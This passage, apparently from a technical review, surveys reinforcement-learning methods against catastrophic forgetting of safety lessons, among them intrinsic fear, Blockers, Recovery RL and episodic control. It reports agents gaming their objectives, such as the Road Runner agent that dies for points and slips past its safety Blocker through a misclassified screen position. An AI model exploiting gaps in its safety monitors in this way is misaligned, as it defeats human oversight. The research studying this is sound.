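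Saunders and colleagues take this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. It shows that the updates are responsible, and that relapses are not limited to DQN or replay buffers. It doesn't show whether the agent relapsed because examples of the disaster had become rare or because the updates were noisy, as in policy churn. More examples should fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

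### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is to train a second network to recognise danger and to keep its examples permanently. The designers have to be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened, but they don't need to know what leads to it. The method, which they call intrinsic fear, adds these steps to DQN:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is the fear radius. The earlier states of the run go into a safe buffer.
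2. After every step, the program trains the second network, the fear model F, on a batch in which half the states come from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. F(s) then estimates how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe soon.
3. The program updates the DQN as usual, but subtracts a penalty from the target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

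The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and grows from zero early in training. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r − λ.

The half-and-half sampling interrupts the cycle. Even if the office robot hasn't fallen for a year, half of every batch used to train the fear model still shows the top of the stairs. The main network's values there can drift, and the robot may start heading that way again. But as soon as it enters a state that the fear model classifies as dangerous, the penalty is added to the main network's training targets. The robot can therefore relearn to avoid the stairs by getting close to them, without falling again.

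Equal sampling also makes the fear model overestimate danger. Suppose 1% of states are danger states, and a spot in the corridor makes up the same share of both the danger buffer and the safe buffer. The true chance of danger there is 1%, but the fear model learns to output 50%.

The penalty changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it could make the agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Write η for a policy's average reward per step, π* for the best policy without the penalty and π_F for the best policy with it. If π* spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, then

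η(π_F) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The penalty lowers the return of π* by at most λε, so the best policy under the penalty must have a penalized return at most λε below the original return of π*. Removing the penalties cannot lower that policy's return, so the same bound holds without them.

If the best policy spends one step in 1,000 in danger, the agent loses at most 0.0005 of reward per step with λ at 0.5, the value in the Atari experiments, and at most 0.04 with λ at 40, the value in Adventure Seeker. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with λ at 40 it guarantees nothing once the best policy spends more than 2.5% of its time in danger. That could easily happen in Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest just below the edge.

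The theorem also assumes a perfect fear model and an agent that finds the best policy. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the resulting loss of reward shrinks as the model gets more training examples. Its proof multiplies a measure of the network's complexity by 3,200, so the guarantee is weak without an enormous number of examples. Both theorems limit only the loss of reward and don't guarantee fewer catastrophes.

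### Mixed results

Intrinsic fear worked best on the toy problems. In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, the agents permanently stopped falling. In Cart-Pole, agents with a short fear radius survived for millions of steps in some runs and failed repeatedly in others. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. A radius of 20 gave earlier and more gradual warnings.

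The three Atari games, in which every lost life counted as a catastrophe, gave a less clear picture:

- In Asteroids, the agent lost fewer lives than the DQN and scored more.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. This is a gain in learning speed. The DQN had no successful policy to forget.
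- In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent scored more but lost lives about as often as the DQN.

Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a way of playing that earned enough extra points to outweigh the lost lives. This is possible with λ at 0.5 because the penalty discourages catastrophes without ruling them out. The fear model may still have predicted the danger accurately while the agent took the risk for the extra points.

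No direct replication of these experiments seems to have appeared, but later researchers have built related methods. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, gave an agent a few remembered examples of dangerous behaviour and penalised it when its recent states resembled them. The agent learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated street without first having to die in them. The method in Miao's *Learning From Failures* (2026) stores short failed episodes and retrieves similar ones while a robot is acting, to steer it away from falls and collisions. It improved the sample efficiency of several standard algorithms by 33% on simulated movement tasks. Miao's method addresses early training, when failures are common, but not the loss of a lesson after failures have become rare.

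### Replaying catastrophes did not help

In the intrinsic fear paper, Lipton and colleagues briefly report trying a simpler remedy, sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the DQN. This did not improve on the ordinary DQN, and they concluded that the idea of a danger zone seemed necessary.

This result does not fit easily with their own explanation. If the agent forgets only because examples of the disaster become rare, making those examples common again should have helped. One possible reason it didn't is that replaying a fall directly corrects only the last step before it. In Adventure Seeker, the replayed entry teaches the network that going right at the edge is worth about 1. Information about the fall reaches a position five moves earlier only through updates on other transitions, one step at a time, and the program does not draw those transitions more often. The danger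 buffer labels all five positions at once, and its labels never change, whereas DQN's targets change with the network's own estimates.

In this test, the agent relapsed even though the program stored the catastrophes and trained on them often. This suggests that storing disasters isn't enough to keep an agent avoiding them. The paper gives no settings or figures for the test, so it doesn't show that every form of extra replay would fail.

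Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, came closest to testing the idea again. They compared real mice with simulated ones, trained with TD-MPC2, in a maze patrolled by a robot predator. The simulated mice took direct paths that brought them close to the predator, while real mice kept to the walls and waited. Prioritised replay sped up the agents' learning but barely changed their behaviour. In a short test of 5,000 steps, agents learned best when half of each batch consisted of bad experiences, the same share that Lipton and colleagues used for their fear model. In longer training, multiplying the penalties by 200 did make the agents noticeably more careful.

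The agents in this study were not forgetting anything. The penalty for being caught and the reward for reaching the goal were both 1, so a slightly risky short cut may have been a reasonable choice. But the experiment supports the same distinction between how often an agent trains on a bad event and what it learns from the event.

Stored examples do seem to help when they train a model of danger. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes a network that infers from demonstrations where an agent must not go. With an earlier method, the network had learned the forbidden area fairly well by the 18th round of training. By the 26th, the agent's behaviour had become so similar to the demonstrations that new updates erased part of the boundary, and by the 30th the agent was crossing it. Keeping a memory of forbidden points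 helped prevent this. A fear model trained only on recent experience would presumably be vulnerable to the same cycle as DQN.

### Imitating an earlier version of the policy

CLEAR, the method mentioned earlier that mixes old experience with new, stores what the agent did and also how it chose. In 2019, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, designed it for agents that learn several tasks in turn. Half of each batch is new experience and half comes from a buffer. Each stored step includes the old policy's action probabilities, μ, and its estimate of the state's value. For the replayed half, the program makes the usual policy-gradient update with truncated importance ratios and adds two penalties:

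Σ μ(a|s) log [ μ(a|s) / π(a|s) ]

[ V(s) now − V(s) then ]²

The first penalty is the KL divergence between the old policy and the current one, and the second keeps the value estimates from drifting. Suppose an earlier version of the office robot turned back at the stairs 95% of the time, and the current version does so only half the time. The KL penalty is then about 0.49 and falls to zero if the robot returns to 95%.

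Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, cycling through the tasks repeatedly. The table shows the average score over all of training.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| One network, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR without the two penalties | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
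| CLEAR, storing about one frame in 200 | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

A single network trained on all three tasks at once did about as well as separate networks, so the low scores without replay came from forgetting, not from incompatible tasks. Ordinary replay prevented most of the forgetting, and the two penalties added a smaller gain on each task. On six Atari games, CLEAR did about as well as or better than two methods that protect important parameters, although one or the other beat it on three of the games.

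Storing past experience evidently helped a great deal here. But each task made up a third of the agent's experience, so even a small random sample contained plenty of every task. A sample that small can miss rare disasters entirely. If the robot fell 100 times, a buffer that kept one step in 200 at random would have a 61% chance of containing none of the falls.

The imitation penalties might still help in that case, because entries in which the robot reached the stairs and turned back are enough to keep it turning back, even without any record of a fall. This works only while the robot still passes the stairs now and then. The penalties also pull the current policy toward rolling forward when an entry comes from an early version that still did so. Rolnick and colleagues expect such entries to matter less over time, as better versions of the policy fill more of the buffer. They did not test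 CLEAR on rare catastrophes, and they warn that imitating the past could do harm if the right behaviour changes.

### Keeping the lesson outside the policy

If training keeps disturbing what the policy has learned, designers can put the lesson in a separate system that the policy's updates don't change. Saunders and colleagues did this with a program called a Blocker. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched an Atari agent play in slow motion, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. They then trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set its threshold low so that it would block too much rather than too little. After that, the Blocker checked every action the agent proposed.

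In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone about once in 100 episodes, but the Blocker stopped it every time. The same Blocker also stopped every attempt by an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the zone.

The method was less successful in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. Agents can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it. The death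 rate then fell to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without supervision. The Blocker is fixed while the agent keeps learning, so the agent can happen upon dangerous situations that the Blocker misclassifies.

The cost in human time also rises steeply once catastrophes are rare:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A Blocker therefore has to learn from the agent's early training, when it still makes frequent mistakes, or from an agent that deliberately tries to enter the zone.

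Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, avoid waiting for the agent's own mistakes by collecting examples of violations before training starts. They might, for example, steer a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle on purpose. From these examples, the program learns a safety critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk × average of Q_risk(s′, a′)

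Here c is 1 if state s already violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose γ_risk is 0.9, the limit is 0.3, and the office robot is on course to fall in three steps. The estimate is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which exceeds the limit, so a second policy, trained only to reduce this risk, takes over from the one that delivers parcels. The safety critic and the recovery policy have their own buffer, which starts with the deliberate violations.

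Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best of five other safety methods in simulation, and about 3 times as many on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. Thananjeyan and colleagues examined the effect of training on violations beforehand in one task, removing a block without toppling its neighbours, and found it critical. In that task, 1,000 stored transitions were enough, and updating the safety critic during later training mattered much less. In most tasks, when violations occurred, the system had already detected the danger and switched to the recovery policy, but the policy couldn't prevent them.

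The task policy learns little about the danger, by design. When the recovery policy takes over, the program records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded at its task. But if the task policy proposes "forward" beside the stairs and the recovery policy turns the robot around, the program records that "forward" led safely back to the corridor. If someone switched the recovery system off, the task policy might well send the robot down the stairs.

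### Safety across changing tasks

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) examined whether agents keep to safety limits when their tasks change. It compared constrained policy optimization, which limits violations, with PPO plus elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which slows changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. PPO plus EWC forgot less of its earlier tasks than constrained policy optimization did, but it ignored safety to collect more reward. Safe EWC, which combines the two approaches, reduced forgetting while taking safety into account.

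*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) comes closer to the Sisyphean curse. In one experiment, a simulated robot switched from operating a faucet to pressing a button, and returned to the button task later in the sequence. The safety rule stayed the same throughout. With constrained policy optimization, safety violations spiked when the button task first appeared and again when it returned. The paper attributes the first spike to the abrupt change of task and the second to forgetting the safety limits, but the change of task may also have caused some of the second spike. Safe EWC avoided both spikes, but probably by giving safety priority over performance.

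## Learners that take their own training history as input

The fear model and the Blocker retain what was learned from a mistake but don't record which version of the agent made it. Such a record might have shown whether bad steering or an occasionally wet floor caused the office robot's ten early falls. A few learners take this kind of record as input, as a label for the version that acted, the policy itself, or a stretch of training during which a policy improved.

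### Labelling experience with its age

Suppose a second robot works on the same floor and is also learning. At first it cuts across the corner by the stairs, so the office robot often collides with it when it rolls forward there. Later the second robot learns to give way. The office robot's buffer then contains both collisions and safe passages for the same action at the same spot. The collisions are out of date because the second robot is part of the office robot's environment, and its behavior has changed.

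This problem had led earlier researchers to keep short buffers or give up replay when several agents learned at once. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to keep the old data. In principle, the value function could take the other agents' network parameters as input, but there are far too many of them. It only has to handle the policies that occur in the buffer, though, and those follow one another in a line as training proceeds. A marker of the position on that line should therefore be enough. Their marker, which they call a fingerprint, consists of the training iteration e and the exploration rate ε, the share of actions that the agents choose at random:

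Q(o, a) becomes Q(o, e, ε, a)

where o is the agent's observation.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, three marines against three and five against five, with a separate learner controlling each marine on one side. Ordinary replay worked better than no replay. With feed-forward networks, which process one observation at a time, adding the fingerprint greatly improved performance. They also tried weighting each old transition by how likely the other agents' actions were under their current policies, relative to their old ones. This helped only slightly, because most of the weights became tiny once exploration had dropped. Combining this weighting with the fingerprint brought no further gain.

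Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, gained less from the fingerprint, and nothing in the smaller battle. They could already estimate how old a run was, because a run full of apparently random moves probably comes from early in training. A simple linear model could predict ε fairly well from the internal state of a network that had never received ε as input. So even an unlabelled buffer contains some information about policy versions, if the learner processes whole runs.

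The fingerprint lets the learner distinguish old data from new, but not learn why the outcomes changed. With the iteration number as a label, the office robot could estimate −100 for going forward early in training and −5 now, without needing 126 safe trips to outweigh ten falls. It would arrive at the same two estimates if the falls had come from a wet floor that has since dried. If a later update ruins its steering again, the early falls will do little to lower the estimate, because the iteration number will be far from those of the bad period.

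### Describing a policy by what it does

A description of the policy's behaviour would handle that relapse better, because a robot that steers badly again would resemble its earlier self. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, trained a network to predict a policy's average return from the policy itself:

V(θ) = average return of the policy with parameters θ

The network's input is a list of the policy's outputs in a few chosen states, called probing states. Harb and colleagues call this list a fingerprint too, although it describes behaviour rather than time.

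Suppose one probing state is the approach to the stairs at full speed, and the office robot's return is −5 if it brakes there and −100 if it doesn't. A version that brakes 10% of the time averages −90.5, and one that brakes 90% of the time averages −14.5. A straight line through these two results predicts −5 for a version that always brakes, although no such version has run. The predicted return rises by 0.95 for each extra percentage point of braking, so the line also shows that the policy should brake more often.

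Comparing versions in this way could also show whether bad steering or the wet floor caused the falls. If steering was the cause, the falls should be concentrated among the versions that rarely braked, whereas if the floor was, careful versions should have fallen too. But many habits change together during ordinary training, so the falls may also correlate with an irrelevant habit that disappeared at the same time.

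On Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing problem, Harb and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly initialised policies for 100 episodes each. They kept only those with an average return of 30 or less, out of a possible 100, and trained the network on the results. They then adjusted the parameters of five new policies step by step to raise the predicted return, without using any new experience. Policies with a single layer reached about 70. For policies with a hidden layer, a network that took the raw parameters as input was useless, while one with 20 probing states brought all five close to the maximum. The likely reason is that a fingerprint ignores parameter differences that don't affect behaviour. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) notes that many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour.

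These were random networks, however, and not earlier versions of one agent. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, applied the idea to an agent's own training. They object that when an ordinary value function follows the current policy, it loses what it had learned about old ones. The simplest of their methods repeats four steps:

1. Add random noise to the current policy's parameters and run the result for one episode.
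2. Store the noisy parameters θ in a replay buffer, together with the episode's return G.
3. Train the value function on the stored pairs, so as to reduce [ G − V(θ) ]².
4. Change the current policy in the direction that raises V(θ).

Each entry in this buffer records one version of the agent and how well it performed, information that DQN's buffer leaves out. The noise also helps with the problem of habits that change together, because it varies the policy in ways unrelated to training progress.

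In Swimmer, a simulated worm that has to move forward, Faccio and colleagues stopped training after 100,000 steps and froze the value function. They then trained five new policies from scratch using only its predictions. The new policies averaged a return of 297, while the best earlier version had reached 225. In another test, they gave the learner a fixed set of 100,000 transitions in which the policy changed every 200 steps. The best policy in the data had a return of 58. New policies reached 237 after 7,000 updates of the value function, but dropped to 167 with further updates. A learner can therefore use the results of old policies to find a better one than any of them, although an experimenter with only the old data would not have known when to stop updating the value function.

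These successes came from small policies. With deep networks, training new policies from the value function alone worked only in the simplest environments. All of the paper's methods also failed on Reacher, a robot-arm task that a standard algorithm learned quickly. Faccio and colleagues fed every policy parameter into the value function, which becomes harder as policies grow. Storing past policies also becomes a problem. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 1,000 versions would take about 14 terabytes.

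Fingerprints could reduce the storage, since a program with fixed probing states would only have to keep the policy's outputs in those states. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) combines fingerprints with Faccio and colleagues' method, and according to *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024), a few probing states are enough for learning complex movement. A few may still not be enough to detect a catastrophe. If none of them resembles the top of the stairs, two versions of the robot could have the same fingerprint although only one of them falls.

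### Imitating an algorithm while it learns

A value function of this kind changes the agent's behaviour only through further updates to the policy. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the history an input to the policy, so behaviour can improve while the parameters stay fixed.

Algorithm Distillation starts by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on thousands of separate tasks and saving everything that each agent observed, did and received as reward, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the agents' actions. Its training minimises

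−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where aₜ is the action that the original agent took, oₜ is what it observed, and hₜ₋₁ is the history before that. Complete histories are too long, so the program trains on slices that span several episodes. The original agents kept improving, so to predict the next action well, the transformer has to infer from a slice how good the agent already is and what a slightly better one would do.

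On a new task, the transformer's context, the recent experience it takes as input, starts empty and fills with its own observations, actions and rewards as it acts. In a test called Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, and it receives a reward only at the goal. The transformer searched in its first episodes and later went to the goal, with no change to its parameters. It did the same in a harder version with an invisible key and door, where fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks had appeared in training.

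In the same paper, Laskin and colleagues trained an identical transformer only on the runs of agents that had finished learning. It mostly failed to explore or improve on new tasks. When they filled its context with the behaviour of a mediocre agent, it stayed mediocre, whereas the transformer trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. The early, bad episodes were evidently useful, because together with the later ones they contained examples of improvement.

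The context also had to be long enough. Learning first appeared when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. Four episodes of 50 steps, as in the key-and-door test, make a context of 200 transitions. At one step per second, the office robot would lose all record of a fall in a little over three minutes, and a longer context would only delay the loss. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the method's main limitation.

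Later work has built on Algorithm Distillation and made its weaknesses clearer. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) points out that collecting the histories may require training thousands of agents, and that the ability to learn from context is unstable. This ability can fade as training continues and the transformer comes to rely on what is stored in its parameters instead. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) still describes Algorithm Distillation as a strong baseline and stresses that the training slices must span several episodes.

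Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on the learning histories of other agents, whose parameters changed as they learned. At test time, the transformer takes its own history as input, but its parameters stay fixed, so any earlier version of it is the same network with less experience in its context. It can respond to a mistake it made two episodes ago, but it has no access to mistakes from its own training.

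### Keeping failures after the agent has stopped failing

An in-context learner that trains on its own runs can suffer from something like the Sisyphean curse. As it masters its training tasks, its recent episodes contain only successes, and it stops getting practice in recovering from failure. Chen and Agrawal (2020) tried to prevent this in a workshop paper, *Learning to Learn from Failures Using Replay*, by giving each training task a memory bank of its most recent failed episodes, including those of earlier versions of the policy. One part of the network summarises each stored failure, and another combines the summaries with the current observation to choose an action.

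In the main test, the agent moves around a grid with several coloured blocks, one of which is the goal and the others traps. It isn't told the goal's colour, so hitting a trap gives it useful information. At test time the bank starts empty and stores the last frame of every failed episode. Over five episodes, this agent did better than SNAIL, an earlier in-context learner that takes all frames from its previous episodes as input. Adding a second trap reduced SNAIL's performance much more than this agent's.

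Chen and Agrawal also varied how many policy versions contributed to the bank. In one condition, the agent repeated the same task until the policy's next update, so many of the stored failures came from a single version. In another, it switched to a random task after each episode, which spread the failures in each bank over more versions. The agent learned much faster in the second condition. This is fairly direct evidence that failures from several past versions can be more useful than the same number from one.

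However, the agent learned by imitating expert actions rather than from rewards, and the failures of old versions were available only during training. On three video games, the memory bank again beat SNAIL, but a policy without memory that received ordinary gradient updates (PPO) after each test episode was competitive, and it did better on the game CoinRun. Chen and Agrawal suspect that this is because only two actions matter there, jumping and moving right, so making the failed one less likely automatically makes the other more likely.

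### Predicting failures from those of weaker versions

Failures from earlier in training have been most clearly useful for testing the finished agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, collecting enough of its falls to learn what caused them would have taken more episodes than training did.

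Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so training had already produced data on falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the training iteration and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew 10,000 starting poses at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same with a simulated racing car, using the shape of the track as the starting condition and counting a collision with a wall as a failure. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find one failure for the median agent of five.

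| How the tester chose starting conditions | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Repeating those of failures in training | no failures found | 10,000 |
| By predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, this cut the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

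The predictor was more reliable than retesting agents under the conditions of their old failures because it generalised from those failures. An agent can learn to handle the exact situations in which it once failed and still fail in similar ones. One of the five humanoid agents did not fall under any of the old failure conditions but could still fall under others.

To estimate how common failures are, rather than just find one, Uesato and colleagues tested risky starting conditions more often and corrected for this with importance weights, as in the rare-event methods described earlier. This cut the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% confidence, from 11,000 to 750 for the car and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid.

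All this assumes that the versions fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product:

f(x, version) = g(x) × h(version)

Here g is how dangerous the starting condition x is for any version, and h is how failure-prone a version is overall. Suppose an early version of the office robot falls on one delivery in 100 and the final version on one in 10,000. Collecting 100 falls takes about 10,000 deliveries with the early version and a million with the final one. If the same routes are dangerous for both, estimating g from the early version takes a hundredth as many deliveries. An error in h doesn't harm the search for failures, because it changes the predicted risk of every route by the same factor.

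The early falls won't reveal a new way to fail that the final version picked up during training. For example, the robot may have learned to save time by cutting a corner that no early version went near. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often. Their estimates of the failure rate suggest that the predictor covered the common kinds of failure in both tests, but neither test deliberately changed how the agent failed.

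Uesato and colleagues measured the failure rates of 50 versions of the humanoid agent from across its training and found that later versions were not consistently safer. They suggest that failures had become too rare in training for the updates to keep reducing them. Random testing could not rank 36 of the versions because it found no failures in them. With the predictor, the researchers could choose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. An engineer who keeps only the latest policy may therefore discard a safer one.

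### Which claims about history fail

These results show that the mistakes of an agent's earlier versions can be useful to a later one. The falls of weaker humanoids helped predict how a stronger one would fall, and the returns of old Swimmer policies led to a better policy than any of them. In StarCraft, labelling old experience with its age worked better than discounting it with importance weights as the policy changed, so discounting is not always the best approach. Algorithm Distillation shows that an agent can correct its behaviour after a failure without any change to its parameters, at least in small tasks with short episodes.

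DQN, PPO and GRPO in their usual forms take none of these inputs, so they don't use their training history in this way. Even the specialised methods use only parts of it. Faccio and colleagues' buffer links each version of the agent to its return, but doesn't record which step went wrong. People testing the agent can use Uesato and colleagues' predictor, but it doesn't change how the agent acts. None of these experiments tested whether access to its history stops an agent from repeating, late in training, a catastrophe it had learned to avoid.

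## Episodic control: choosing actions from stored outcomes

In DQN, a stored fall can affect the office robot's behaviour only through repeated small changes to its network. Episodic control lets the robot use its memory of the fall directly. At the top of the stairs, it looks up how earlier visits to similar places turned out and takes the action with the best stored outcome. A fall on the first delivery can therefore change the robot's route on the second.

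*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons why learning through a network alone is slow: step sizes are small, large rewards are too rare for the network to predict well, and one-step targets are slow to carry reward information back to earlier states. A store of full returns avoids much of this, because each entry already includes the later rewards, and writing one entry doesn't alter the others.

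### Lengyel and Dayan's episodic controller

The idea of episodic control comes from Lengyel and Dayan (2007), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, named for the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering events. They asked why an animal would act on its memory of a single event when it could use statistics from many. They answered that using the statistics takes a lot of calculation. An agent with a model of the world has to search through possible sequences of actions, whereas it can repeat a sequence that once worked without searching. Any shortcuts in the search introduce errors, and when the agent has little experience, its options look almost equally good, so even small errors can make it choose the wrong one.

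Lengyel and Dayan tested this on simulated decision trees. An agent made two successive choices, chance influenced where each one led, and the reward came at the end. Whenever the reward was larger than the agent could have expected, their episodic controller stored the states and actions that had led to it. When the agent next reached one of those states, the controller followed the stored sequence. If it had stored several sequences for that state, it followed the one with the highest reward.

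With little experience, the episodic controller outperformed a planner that made errors, and its advantage lasted longer when each action had more possible outcomes. A planner without errors set the upper limit on performance. Lengyel and Dayan chose the size of the planner's errors by hand, so their results show that episodic control can outperform planning, but not how often it would. Further experience barely improved the controller, which still performed rather poorly at the end.

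This controller cannot learn from a disaster such as a fall, because it stores only outcomes that are better than expected.

### Model-Free Episodic Control

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into an agent that plays video games from the images on the screen. Model-Free Episodic Control, or MFEC, keeps a separate table of outcomes for each action and works like this:

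1. The program reduces each image of 84 × 84 pixels to a key of 64 numbers. The simplest way is to multiply the image by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between images.
2. It looks up the key in each action's table. If the key is there, the program uses the stored value. If not, it averages the values of the k nearest keys, with k = 11 in the Atari tests.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except for a random move about once in 200 steps.
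4. At the end of the episode, the program works backward through the steps, calculates the return R that followed each one, and updates the tables:

Q(s, a) ← R if the entry is new

Q(s, a) ← max( Q(s, a), R ) if it already exists

Updating the tables involves no gradient or step size, so the agent can start repeating a good run after experiencing it once. Once a table holds a million entries, each new entry replaces the one that has gone unused the longest.

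### Neural Episodic Control

Neural Episodic Control, or NEC, also has a table for each action, but it learns its keys. A network like DQN's turns the image into a key h, and training adjusts the network to make the value estimates more accurate. This helps in games where a few pixels decide the outcome, because a random projection gives those pixels no special weight. The estimate is a weighted average of the stored values vᵢ of the 50 nearest keys:

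Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σ k(h, hⱼ)

k(h, hᵢ) = 1 / ( ‖h − hᵢ‖² + 0.001 )

The function k, called a kernel, gives closer keys more weight. Suppose the office robot has only three memories of going forward near its current position. The nearest is a fall, with a value of −100 and a squared distance of 0.001. The other two are safe trips, each with a value of −5, at squared distances of 0.009 and 0.099. The kernel values are 500, 100 and 10, so the fall gets 82% of the weight and the estimate for going forward is about −83. The kitchen route returns −12, which is better, so the robot turns back after a single fall.

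If the fall were the most distant of the three memories, it would get less than 2% of the weight. The estimate would be about −6.6, and the robot would go forward. Whether a stored disaster changes behaviour therefore depends on how close its key is to the key for the current situation.

NEC stores an n-step return with n = 100 and takes the final estimate from its tables. If exactly the same key already exists, the program updates its value much as Q-learning does:

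vᵢ ← vᵢ + α ( new return − vᵢ )

If a state's key is not already in memory, Neural Episodic Control (NEC) adds a new entry. Pritzel and colleagues found that α, the learning rate for stored values, could be large, so these values can change much faster than the network. NEC also trains the network, the keys and the values on samples from a small replay buffer, so it combines retrieval with replay.

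### A fast start, then slower learners catch up

Pritzel and colleagues compared these agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the median score across the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

| Frames of play | DQN | DQN with prioritised replay | MFEC | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | −0.7% | −2.4% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 2.7% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
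| 10 million | 15.7% | 22.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| 20 million | 26.8% | 38.6% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 40 million | 52.7% | 89.0% | 61.9% | 83.3% |

In 2017 this was a large gain in learning speed, but prioritised replay had overtaken NEC by 40 million frames, or 185 hours of play. On mean score, which a few games with very high scores can dominate, three other methods were already ahead of NEC at 20 million frames, and even plain DQN was ahead by 40 million.

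MFEC followed the same pattern in Blundell and colleagues' own tests. It initially learned faster than the other methods in all five Atari games tested, but some of those methods later passed it in Q\*bert and River Raid. Blundell and colleagues explain that episodes get longer as the agent improves, so each one adds relatively less new experience, while a network can generalise more widely from past experience.

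They also tested MFEC in Labyrinth, a set of simulated 3D environments. In one, the agent collected apples worth +1 each and had to avoid lemons worth −1. MFEC needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level of play that took A3C, the policy-gradient method from the Pong experiments, more than 40 million. In a maze with one apple and three lemons, MFEC's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C's never did.

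Memory doesn't account for all of NEC's gain over DQN. Boyle and Blomkvist (2024), in *Elements of episodic memory*, warn that comparisons between whole algorithms rarely isolate what the memory contributes. One of their examples is reward clipping, which DQN uses and NEC doesn't. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with clipped rewards mostly collected small items, while NEC learned to make the enemies vulnerable and attack them for more points. In Pong and Boxing, where clipping changes nothing, NEC still learned much faster but did not reach a higher final score. For an agent that must avoid catastrophes, the absence of clipping could matter as much as the memory, because the agent then stores a penalty of −5,000 at full size.

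### Remembering only the best outcome

Suppose an action in some state returns +10 the first time, −1,000 the second and +8 the third. MFEC keeps only the highest return, so its stored value for the action is still 10 after all three tries. If another action reliably returns 5, the agent will still prefer the first one, even though that action has averaged about −327.

Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unsuitable for worlds with randomness, where it would make an agent strongly risk-seeking because the stored value can never go down. They also tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, but this did worse in preliminary tests. It would not help in this example either, because the +8 would overwrite the −1,000.

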